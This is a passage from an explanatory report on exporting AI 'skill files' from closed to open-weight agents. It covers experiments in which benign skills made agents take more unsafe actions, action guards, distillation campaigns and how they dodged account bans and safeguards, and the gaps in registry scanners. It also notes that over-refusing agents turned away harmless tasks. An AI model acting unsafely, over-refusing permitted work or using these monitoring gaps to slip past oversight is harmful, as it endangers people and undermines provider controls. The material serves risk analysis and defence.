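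The limit is also temporary. Recent estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind frontier models, so a procedure that no open-weight model can follow today may work next year with no change to the file. The file would matter most until open-weight models could work out the procedure themselves. These experiments don't show how long that would take for a restricted model's procedures, because they tested only harmless tasks that public models can already do.

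## Harmless skills and harmful requests: the Nanyang experiment

A skill file does not include the source model's refusals, so any refusal has to come from the receiving model. The transfer experiments described so far did not test whether receiving models would refuse, because every task was harmless.

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore sent harmful requests to agents that had skills made only from harmless work. The agents took more unsafe actions with the skills than without them. The tools were simulated and the skills covered ordinary procedures, so the experiment doesn't show how well dangerous expertise would transfer.

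### Skills made from harmless work

One skill in the study explains how to publish a promotional picture. The agent downloads an image, edits it as requested, posts it with a caption, and checks that the posting tool confirms success. A marketing assistant and someone posting a fake picture to mislead people would both follow these steps. It is impossible to tell from the file how the skill will be used, because that depends on a later request.

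Zhang and colleagues call a skill benign if it describes a procedure for a harmless purpose and contains no harmful aim or deliberately unsafe instructions. To make most of their skills, they collected successful runs on harmless tasks, discarded the failed steps, and replaced names, addresses and other specifics with placeholders. GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, then turned what remained into a skill with two to six steps and a final check. The researchers did not use harmful requests to write or select the skills.

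Four of the five models that ran the skills were open-weight: Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B and Nemotron-30B. The fifth was GPT-5.4-nano, the closed model that wrote the skill files. Running its files on the open-weight models comes close to skill export. But GPT-5.4-nano wasn't clearly better at the tasks than those models, so the results don't show what a file from a much stronger model would do.

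Each agent attempted every request twice, once with no skills and once with the three skills that best matched the request. The model, tools, starting conditions and general safety instruction stayed the same. The requests came in pairs, one harmless and one harmful, from three benchmarks.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of the three benchmarks to deliberate misuse. It contains multi-step tasks in which the user openly asks for something malicious, such as fraud or harassment, and each task has a harmless counterpart. For example, one harmful task asks for a forged passport, and its counterpart asks to report a lost passport to a consulate. Zhang and colleagues used 101 of these pairs, another 65 from LPS-Bench, which covers computer work such as editing code and managing files, and 150 from SafeAgentBench, where a simulated household robot can cause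 fires, breakages and spills.

### The three measures

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the agents did on the harmless requests and, in two different ways, how much harm they did on the harmful ones:

```
accuracy on harmless tasks = success on harmless requests, by each
                             benchmark's own scoring

unsafe action rate         = runs with at least one unsafe action
                             ------------------------------------
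                             runs on harmful requests

harmful completion         = runs that reach the harmful goal
                             --------------------------------
                             runs on harmful requests
```

An unsafe action is a step the agent carries out that breaks the benchmark's safety rules. If an agent takes one forbidden step and then gives up, the run counts toward the unsafe action rate but not toward harmful completion. If the agent only proposes the step and something blocks it, the run counts toward neither.

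The two measures of harm are useful for different risks. A company whose agent might damage files halfway through a task should care about every unsafe action. When someone deliberately uses an exported skill to do harm, completion matters more, because a half-finished fraud usually gains them little.

### More help with both kinds of request

Over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. They raised the unsafe action rate by 10.3 points too, and harmful completion by 6.1. The table shows averages over the five models, in per cent, without and with skills. They are arithmetic on the published scores:

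| Benchmark | Accuracy on harmless tasks | Unsafe action rate | Harmful completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 64.6 → 75.4 | 24.7 → 30.9 | 10.3 → 12.7 |
| LPS-Bench | 32.3 → 45.0 | 49.5 → 58.5 | 33.0 → 37.0 |
| SafeAgentBench | 64.1 → 71.5 | 55.2 → 70.9 | 32.6 → 44.7 |

The unsafe action rate rose in all 15 combinations, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Harmful completion rose in 13, but much of that increase came from the household tasks. Without them, the average increase would be 3.2 points instead of 6.1. In one household task, a model refused to microwave a mobile phone when it had no skills, but with skills it recognised the danger and still put the phone in the microwave and switched it on.

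On AgentHarm, where users ask for harm outright, the effect on completion was much smaller:

| Model | Unsafe action rate | Harmful completion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 22.8 → 30.7 | 8.9 → 13.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.4 → 13.5 | 6.9 → 6.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 23.8 → 27.7 | 13.9 → 17.8 |
| Nemotron-30B | 17.2 → 26.1 | 7.9 → 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.5 → 56.4 | 13.9 → 15.8 |

Harmful completion rose by 0 to 5 points, or about 2.4 on average, with completed tasks increasing from 52 to 64 in 505 runs. The same skills raised accuracy on the harmless counterparts by 10.8 points. The skills seem to have helped much less with malicious goals than with ordinary ones, though the comparison is rough because AgentHarm's own scoring gives partial credit.

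Even those 12 tasks are weak evidence about real crimes. Andriushchenko and colleagues say their simulated tools are proxies for harm and make the tasks easier and less realistic. They designed the benchmark mainly to test refusals, and its tasks aren't dangerous abilities in themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs on the same request with and without skills. Their figures match those for Qwen3-30B. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent never reached the harmful goal, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed them. The AgentHarm counts are less one-sided, with 14 runs becoming unsafe and six becoming safe, and chance could explain some of that difference.

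The effect also appeared when Zhang and colleagues used skills written by experts instead of a model. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points and the unsafe action rate by 12.7 points.

Improving the skills also made them less safe. Zhang and colleagues revised the skills for AgentHarm and SafeAgentBench over 100 rounds, keeping a change only if it improved results on harmless validation tasks. Accuracy rose by a further 9.6 points on average, the unsafe action rate by 4.9 and harmful completion by 5.4. WikiSkill accepts changes in a similar way. A developer who watches only the validation score would see steady improvement and miss the increase in unsafe actions and harmful completions.

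### Procedure and refusal

A skill adds several hundred words to what the model reads, and long instructions might weaken its refusals whatever they contain. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the matching skills with random ones from the same collection, or with neutral text of the same length that had nothing to do with the task. The table gives the average unsafe action rate in each condition. The benchmark averages, and the whole column for no skill, are arithmetic on the published scores:

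| Benchmark | No skill | Neutral text | Random skills | Matching skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 24.7% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 30.9% |
| LPS-Bench | 49.5% | 42.1% | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| SafeAgentBench | 55.2% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% |
| All three | 43.1% | 39.1% | 43.4% | 53.4% |

Agents took more unsafe actions on all three benchmarks only when the skill suited the request. Length can't explain the increase, since neutral text lowered the rate of unsafe actions. Random skills left the overall average almost unchanged from the average without skills, and they lowered the rate on AgentHarm.

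A further test, on Qwen3-30B, separated the steps of each skill from its description. With only the description, which includes the skill's purpose and when to use it, the unsafe action rate on AgentHarm was 16.8%. The rate was 35.6% with only the steps and 30.7% with the whole skill. Removing the steps also lowered the rate on the other two benchmarks, by 19.4 points for household tasks and 7.7 for computer work. The shortened versions differ in length as well as content, so length may explain part of the effect, but together with the random skills, the test suggests that usable instructions are the main cause.

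The original records of the harmless runs had less effect than the skills made from them. On the household tasks, Qwen3-30B acted unsafely in 70.7% of runs with the records and 86.7% with the skills. That makes sense if the text causes harm because it is useful, since a skill is easier to apply to a new request than a log of an old one.

It's less clear whether the instructions make a model more willing to act or help an already willing model get the tool calls right. None of the three measures counts refusals, so they can't distinguish between these effects. In the phone example, the model plainly became more willing. Random household skills also raised the unsafe action rate, even though they described the wrong task, which suggests a general push towards acting. However, even a skill for the wrong task can show a model the right format for its commands.

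A different team, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found a similar effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using different models and two other ways of saving experience. Agents built on seven models saved notes and workflows from harmless tasks only. When the agents reused the workflows, they completed a larger share of harmful requests with every model on all three benchmarks. With GPT-4o on one web benchmark, continually updated notes raised that share from 37% to 51%, while extra instructions of the same length raised it only to 38%.

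Zhao and colleagues also read the cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. They concluded that in most of them, the saved experience made the agent more willing to continue with a task. In a minority, ranging from 0% to 39% depending on the model and benchmark, it mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent could complete a harmful task it had previously failed at. Both explanations therefore seem true, but willingness is probably more important.

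When Zhao and colleagues let agents save examples of refusing harmful tasks, harmful completion rose much less, but the agents also did worse on harmless tasks because they refused too many. Similar warnings in an exported skill might stop an honest user's agent from making a dangerous mistake. They would do little against a user determined to misuse the skill, who could simply edit the plain-text file.

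### A guard on the receiving side

If the skill is harmless but the request isn't, a safeguard has to check the agent's proposed actions. Zhang and colleagues tested such a guard, following a method from *ToolSafe* (2026). Before each action, a language model reads the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps and the proposed action, then allows or blocks that action. A block ends the run. The guard never reads the skill file, so persuasive instructions in it can't influence the guard directly.

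These are the results for an agent with skills, in per cent, without and with the guard. They too appear to come from Qwen3-30B alone:

| Benchmark | Unsafe action rate | Harmful completion | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 30.7 → 6.9 | 13.9 → 2.0 | 79.0 → 71.9 |
| LPS-Bench | 66.2 → 20.0 | 55.4 → 3.1 | 60.0 → 52.3 |
| SafeAgentBench | 86.7 → 44.0 | 52.7 → 28.7 | 70.3 → 67.6 |

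The guard cut the unsafe action rate by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points. On AgentHarm, the guarded agent was no more dangerous with skills than without them. On the household tasks, it still acted unsafely in 44% of runs.

It also blocked legitimate work, which lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 7.7 points. Accuracy stayed above that of an unguarded agent with no skills, but by only 1.5 points on LPS-Bench. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports a similar effect on AgentHarm, where every defence in its comparison made agents refuse more harmless tasks.

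Checking the skill file instead works better when the file itself contains the harm. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from a mix of malicious and harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm reappeared in a new session that contained only harmless requests. Their defence, SafeEvolve, examines each skill when an agent writes it, deletes unsafe passages, and favours safer skills when an agent looks for one to use. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%.

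Zhang and colleagues' skills contain no unsafe passages to delete. SafeEvolve can also retire a skill after repeated harmful outcomes, which might eventually remove the picture-posting procedure, but then everyone would lose a useful skill because of what one person asked for.

All these defences run in the harness or in the agent's skill library, and whoever operates the agent decides whether to install them. A company whose staff load skills from outside has good reason to accept the loss of accuracy, as does a provider that hosts an open-weight model for customers. But someone who runs the agent on their own computer and wants to use the skill for harm has every reason to leave the defences out.

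The remaining safeguard is the receiving model's trained refusals, which vary a lot. On AgentHarm without skills, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b acted unsafely in 8.4% of runs and the closed GPT-5.4-nano in 51.5%. Yet some strong open-weight models refuse little in areas where closed models are strict. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 27 July. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive cyber operations. For those tasks, a skill file would have no refusals to overcome and could matter only by making the model more competent.

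### What an API filter can judge

A provider can still try to stop a procedure before anyone saves it, using filters that check the content of a request and its reply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that evaluates the two together, which helps it detect a harmful reply that looks harmless on its own. Written rules define what the filter should allow, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what it should block, such as help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

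Anthropic treats refusing a harmless request as an error and has worked to make such refusals rare. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, a rate 87% lower than the original version's. By that standard, a filter that refused to explain how to edit and post a picture would be faulty, because both the request and the reply are harmless. The harmful request comes later, goes to another model, and may come from someone who has never used Anthropic's products.

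A filter that screens each request by its content therefore provides no basis for refusing a harmless procedure, even if the procedure will later make a harmful task easier, though it can still refuse one that is dangerous in itself. The filter lets through general competence, such as knowing which tool to call next and how to check that it worked.

The provider probably loses little when procedures as ordinary as these are exported. Expert-written skills raised the unsafe action rate at least as much as the ones GPT-5.4-nano wrote, and WikiSkill showed that open-weight models can often develop good skills themselves. If OpenAI had refused to write any of the files in this experiment, someone else could have supplied them.

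Permitted material may be more useful when it comes from a specialised field close to a dangerous one. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on permitted outputs of a safeguarded one recovered about 40% of a capability gap in a hazardous chemistry domain. The study trained model weights rather than exporting skills, so the figure can't be applied to skill files. No published study seems to have tested the same question with skill files.

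A provider could refuse more requests in such fields, but that would also turn away the students and working chemists who make most of them. Looking for suspicious patterns across an account's requests may work better, since each request can be harmless on its own.

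## Detecting extraction at the API and screening files in public registries

Providers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, mainly to catch rival companies that train on their models' outputs. In 2026 they reported very large campaigns of this kind, exposed by signs such as coordinated fake accounts. Those signs are mostly absent when one customer works out a procedure and saves it. If the customer publishes the file, a public registry can scan it, but registry scanners mainly protect the person who installs a skill. Nobody seems to have published a test of API monitoring or registry scanning on dangerous procedures exported from a closed model.

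### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

In a February memo, OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. StratNews Global quotes the memo, in which OpenAI also accuses DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

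Anthropic has published counts. Of the 16 million exchanges in its February accusation, Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. The letter alleged 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. By September, the accusations covered seven companies, all based in China. These are the figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

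| Company | Exchanges | Period | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |
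| MiniMax | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| SenseTime | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba's total overlaps with the total in the June letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

The companies collected the material in different ways. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the answers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models.

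All these numbers come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter export controls. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce had already responded to earlier accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, rejected the idea that Chinese companies distil American models, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries.

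Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted users can reach, and this is reassuring for staged access. But a count of attacks wouldn't include a vetted user who saves a procedure during permitted work, because that isn't an attack.

### What gave the campaigns away

A single request from one of these campaigns can look harmless. In February, Anthropic gave the example of asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many customers do. Such a request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

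Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. In Moonshot's case, the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Coordination across accounts can matter much more for detecting extraction than the traffic on any one account. Xiaomi's 400,000 requests, spread over 1,500 accounts and 20 days, come to about 13 requests per account per day, fewer than an agent can send while fixing one bug.

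Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It runs classifiers built to recognise extraction and can require users to verify their identity. It has also made transcripts less useful for training. Claude summarises its internal reasoning before it replies, and newer safeguards make it harder to trick the model into revealing the full reasoning.

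Account bans and model safeguards have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities after the model's safeguards hindered its attempts. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because it judged their safeguards weaker.

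Zhipu's case is the most relevant to skill export. Safeguards on a dangerous subject affect a request whether the user wants training data or a single procedure. In both cases, a user who encounters strict safeguards on one model can try another, so the protection a strict provider offers depends partly on what its competitors allow.

Most of the other measures have little effect on skill export. Summarising a model's reasoning deprives a company of training material, but a skill file records the steps of the work, which the user can see anyway. When Hugging Face's staff had Claude build a kernel, the code, their corrections and the test results were all in the session. Hiding these from customers would make the product much less useful.

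### One skill file among millions of exchanges

The skills that Gemini developed in WikiSkill averaged 81 lines. Even the long process of developing them involved little API traffic compared with a distillation campaign. The spreadsheet skill took about 1,000 attempts, which would be 20,000 exchanges if each attempt used 20, a figure chosen only for illustration. Alibaba's campaign at its peak sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 20,000 every ten minutes.

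Hugging Face's approach needed only one working session, no larger than many other customers' sessions, so volume is almost useless for detecting whether someone is exporting a skill.

WikiSkill's method runs the same kind of task repeatedly and compares the results, which leaves a pattern that a provider could recognise. But companies also do this when they test a new product or check that an update hasn't broken anything, so the provider might not be able to tell why a customer is doing it.

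Distillation can also do broader damage than a skill file. In Anthropic's research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects, whereas a skill file for spreadsheets doesn't add such abilities. A provider with limited staff therefore has good reason to investigate large distillation campaigns first, although a single skill file could still matter if it contained a dangerous procedure.

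The rules are also clearer for distillation. Anthropic said the February campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. It defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale effort to copy one model's capabilities into another without authorisation. A customer who uses their own account, works openly and saves one procedure doesn't fit that description.

Export law may not help much either. Kevin Wolf, a former US official responsible for export administration, told Fortune (2026) in a discussion of distillation that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". If millions of queries don't count as exporting the model, one saved procedure probably doesn't either, though the law might still cover technical information in the file.

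### What a provider can still observe

While the user works with the source model, the provider can see who is asking, what they want, and whether they keep returning to one sensitive task. These signals are more promising than query volume because they can be useful even when the user doesn't need millions of answers.

In one of Anthropic's investigations of biological research, a classifier blocked a request for help with risky research. Investigators were worried enough by the subject and the institution to look further, and they found a platform that served dozens of researchers. In another, a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about one dangerous virus. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

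That last result shows how much judgement the work requires. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields, so providers also need information about accounts and institutions, and stored records of use. In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Toner (2026) said that the leading companies' layered monitoring has had "mixed success", and that they have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

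A difficult procedure usually takes many attempts and corrections, all on the same subject, which gives a provider several chances to notice. But in one of the biology cases, Claude drafted a complete proposal for sensitive research in about an hour, and Anthropic's classifiers didn't block it because the stated aim was to make a virus less harmful.

Repeated sensitive work is also a poor warning sign among vetted users. A security professional in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's verification programme may look for vulnerabilities all day, as the programme intends. The provider can see a request to save the method as a skill, but both companies recommend doing that. These signs are therefore least useful for the people who can obtain the most valuable procedures, and the provider has to rely on what it knows about them and their employers.

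### Skill files in real attacks

It is unclear whether any real attacker has moved a saved procedure from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. Anthropic's September report includes two cases that come close. In one, a suspected state-sponsored hacking group refined Claude Code skills that drove much of its operation. In the other, a research platform sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

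Neither case is skill export as Anthropic describes it. The hackers used their skill files to direct work in Claude Code, and the platform moved requests between models without transferring a procedure that Claude had written. The hackers' case does show that serious attackers find skill files useful enough to maintain. Anthropic disrupted the group's activity, but the group presumably still has its skill files.

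A provider's threat report is also unlikely to document a complete case of export. Anthropic can see an attacker develop a skill with Claude, but it can't see the same file running on the attacker's own computer. Someone would have to connect the two, perhaps by finding the file on a seized machine or a server the attacker left exposed. A lack of documented cases would therefore be weak evidence that export doesn't happen.

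### ClawHub's growth and its scanners

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 skills there in March and 65,175 in June, 91 days later.

Few people seem to review these files. Almost 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. Xiong and Zhang matched patterns in the text and found signs of at least one powerful action, such as running commands or connecting to the internet, in 85% of the skills they could analyse. A match doesn't prove that a skill is dangerous, but a careful reviewer would have many skills to check.

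ClawHub therefore depends heavily on automated scanners. Three of them gave a clear result for 61,990 skills and disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%). All three flagged the same skill in only 446 cases.

To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and discussed the cases where they differed. They decided that 69 deserved a closer look by a person. The figures below are estimates for the 276 skills from which Xiong and Zhang drew the sample:

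| Scanner | Share of problem skills it flagged | Share of acceptable skills it passed | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.1% | 81.3% | 67.4% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 95.4% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 84.5% | 50.7% |

Even the most sensitive scanner missed nearly two in five of the skills that worried the reviewers. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The sample is small and includes only skills whose files exactly matched a copy saved in March, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

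Some disagreement is expected because the scanners inspect different things. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain in *ClawHub Security Signals* that VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines with services that track dangerous websites. Static analysis searches code and text for patterns such as access to passwords. Nvidia's SkillSpector uses a language model to look for problems in the instructions, such as requests for more access than the skill needs.

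Koc and colleagues work for Nvidia and the foundation behind OpenClaw. In their data, VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry finally rated malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 7% of those, but 75% of the skills rated suspicious. A language model produced the final ratings, so these percentages measure agreement with the registry's own automated system.

### Harm to the installer and harm to others

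The scanners mainly address attacks in which a skill's author deceives the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues cite an audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills that found 341 malicious ones, including some that stole passwords or gave an attacker control of the user's computer.

An exported procedure for misuse may involve no deception, since its author and user can want the same thing and the file can work exactly as described. It may also contain no malware. About four in five skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset had no bundled files beyond the main instructions, so an antivirus engine would have little to examine.

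The two kinds of harm overlap. A skill for breaking into computer systems might include a known hacking tool, which VirusTotal could recognise, or commands that SkillSpector flags as dangerous. But the same features appear in skills that defenders use to test their own systems, so a flag wouldn't show what the procedure was for. The reviewers in Xiong and Zhang's study looked for concerns such as threats to privacy, finances or the integrity of a system, not for how useful a skill would be for misuse.

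Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, found 705 skills that every scanner and the registry's final check had rated clean, although each told the agent to do something many organisations forbid. The skills came from 135 publishers, one of which accounted for 506 of them. One skill tells the agent to download a program from the internet and run it immediately. The skill isn't malicious and the program comes from a real company, but a bank might still not want an agent to run it unsupervised.

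Taneja and Weber also had an agent follow 39 real skills in an isolated environment. The agent ran 144 commands, only two of which appeared word for word in the skills' documentation. About a third of the commands had a type of effect that no code in the documentation had. Scanning a skill's file therefore can't reveal everything an agent will do with it.

Their company, Pheo, makes a gate that checks each command before it runs. In a separate test with 53 skills, the agent attempted a risky action with 23 of them, and the gate stopped all 23. The gate did much worse when Taneja and Weber disguised the commands. Like the guard in the Nanyang experiment, it does little against a user who controls the computer and wants to cause harm.

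A registry could add a check for dangerous procedures. ClawHub already has a language model read each skill and choose a final rating, so the same model could judge whether the instructions would help someone seriously harm others. This check might catch a procedure that is dangerous in itself, but not an ordinary one such as the picture-posting skill from the Nanyang experiment.

The registry would also have to judge the file without knowing which model, if any, helped write it. Nearly every ClawHub listing names its owner, but the skill format doesn't require the author to disclose the model. A procedure from Claude Mythos could look the same as one from a public model or a textbook. The registry also never sees the conversation that produced the file, which might have revealed what the author wanted it for.

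### Copies outside the registry

Even with a perfect scanner, a registry could only control which skills it continues to offer. Half of the skills on ClawHub in June had at least 515 recorded downloads. Some of those downloads may have been automatic or repeated, but removing a skill after several hundred downloads would still leave many copies in use.

Xiong and Zhang copied ClawHub's public archive of skill files before it went offline between March and June, and they used their copy for the rest of the study. Nobody did anything wrong, and the researchers needed the files to check the scanners. A user could just as easily keep a copy of a skill that was later withdrawn.

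ClawHub is also only one place to find skills. Its 65,175 skills would be about 3% of the roughly 2 million that Li and colleagues counted across public collections. Other sites may screen more carefully or not screen at all.

Screening public registries doesn't catch files that people share privately. An employee can email one to a colleague or put it on a shared drive. A Glasswing partner can give a useful method directly to another security team, as Anthropic's sharing rules seem to allow. Most people who share privately probably have a good reason, and publishing would sometimes be worse because everyone could then get the method. But someone with a dangerous procedure also has a reason to avoid a registry, since publishing there would link an account to the file and invite strangers to inspect it.

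## Two proposals: governance beyond the model, and stricter access tiers

Once someone has a skill file on a private computer, neither the source model's provider nor a registry can control its use. Two proposals from 2026 address related problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI want rules that also cover the software, organisations and computers around a model. The SAFE AI Foundation wants fewer people to have access to the strongest models. Neither proposal mentions skill files or includes an experiment, so their likely effect on skill export can only be inferred, and nearly all the evidence on export comes from harmless tasks.

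### Gains from outside the model

Developers and regulators usually try to control AI risk one model at a time. A developer tests what a new model can do, then decides what protections it needs and whether to release it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this model-level governance. It assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data that went into training it. They argue that it works less well as more progress comes from "non-model gains", improvements that don't depend on a better base model. They describe three main kinds:

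- **Inference gain** comes from giving a model more computation when it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- **Systems gain** comes from what people add after standard training, such as tools, elaborate instructions or fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
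- **Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developers and testers didn't have, such as classified data or specialised government hardware.

Skill files seem to count as a systems gain because they leave the model's weights unchanged, although Goemans and colleagues don't make that classification. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly describes a skill as a reusable update to an agent's own configuration. A file could also bring an asset gain if it contained restricted information, such as an undisclosed software flaw.

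Skill export complicates the idea of a non-model gain. The receiving model improves without further training, but the procedure may exist only because another company trained a better source model. An advance in a closed model can then become a non-model gain for an open-weight one. The open-weight model's developer can't test for this before release if nobody has written the procedure yet.

Improving the system around a model also costs little compared with training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the techniques they reviewed improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. They suggested a safety buffer, so that restrictions begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

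Goemans and colleagues add that once people know the recipe for a scaffold, the software that organises a model's work, "it proliferates freely", whereas a proprietary model doesn't. This applies at least as strongly to a skill file, because it is a recipe that many agents can load directly.

Some of their recommendations would improve model-level governance itself. Developers could ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. They could also watch public sites for new techniques and retest released models. A developer might notice a popular skill this way, but not one that people share privately. If a retest showed that an open-weight model had become dangerous, the developer still couldn't recall the weights.

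### Applying the other layers to an exported file

Goemans and colleagues also recommend governing AI systems, the organisations behind them, agents and cloud computing. They add societal resilience as a further layer because they expect some harm to get past the others. What each layer could do about an exported file depends on who runs the file and where.

**System governance** places some responsibility on companies that build products on models, when the product is much more capable than the model alone. A company that sells a coding agent could test it with widely used skills and check risky actions before they run. But someone who loads a skill into an open-source harness has built the system themselves, so no company does this testing or checking.

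Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, would give the organisation that deploys an agent the final say over the agent's important actions, because it bears the consequences. Wang is promoting his own framework, but the idea would suit a hospital that runs exported skills on its own open-weight model. The hospital could require approval for certain actions wherever the skill came from. The approval requirement would not stop a deployer who wants to cause harm.

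**Entity governance** covers how an organisation makes decisions and handles risk, through measures such as reporting channels and safety committees. Stricter versions would require some organisations to register or get authorisation. These measures could help most before a file leaves the organisation. For example, a member of a restricted access programme could decide which procedures its staff may keep, where they store them, and who must approve sharing them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that entity governance works poorly when models are open-weight or responsibility is scattered. If a former employee runs the file at home, the employer may have a legal claim but has no practical control over how the file is used.

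**Agent governance** limits what agents may do, gives them identities, and sets rules for how they interact. On a private computer, the user decides whether the agent has an identity or any limits. An outside service such as a bank could still refuse to deal with unidentified agents. That would block a procedure that needs the bank, but not one that only edits local files.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) treats provenance, or tracing where a skill came from, as an unsolved problem. It suggests cryptographically linking each skill to the recorded attempt that justified adding it to a library. A company could then refuse files without such a link. This would protect careful users from unknown files, but the instructions would work just as well without the link.

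**Cloud governance** matters when the user rents the hardware. A cloud provider could verify its customers' identities, scan for signs of serious misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these checks are most promising together. For instance, a content warning combined with a sudden rise in computation might justify inspecting selected records, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for the activity.

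A cloud provider might therefore notice someone using an exported file when the source model's provider couldn't. This could matter for larger open-weight models, since few people own a data-centre GPU like the one Lan and colleagues used to run Qwen3.5-122B. But a good skill can reduce the work a model has to do, as SKILL-DISCO's functions did by replacing many small actions with a few calls. A search for unusual computation could then miss the skill's use.

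Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring content in the cloud on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. Monitoring customers who rent hardware to run their own models might also require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it. Cloud checks don't cover a model running on the user's own laptop.

**Societal resilience** works wherever the file runs, because it makes an attack harder to complete or limits the damage. Goemans and colleagues give the example of the US AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders. A supplier that screens properly can refuse a dangerous order whether the buyer's instructions came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

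Shevlane describes laboratories that make DNA to order and can check each request. As DNA synthesis machines became more widely available, people began to call for locks inside them. An open-weight model raises a similar problem, but anyone with a copy can change the software, and its refusals are much easier to remove than a lock in a physical machine.

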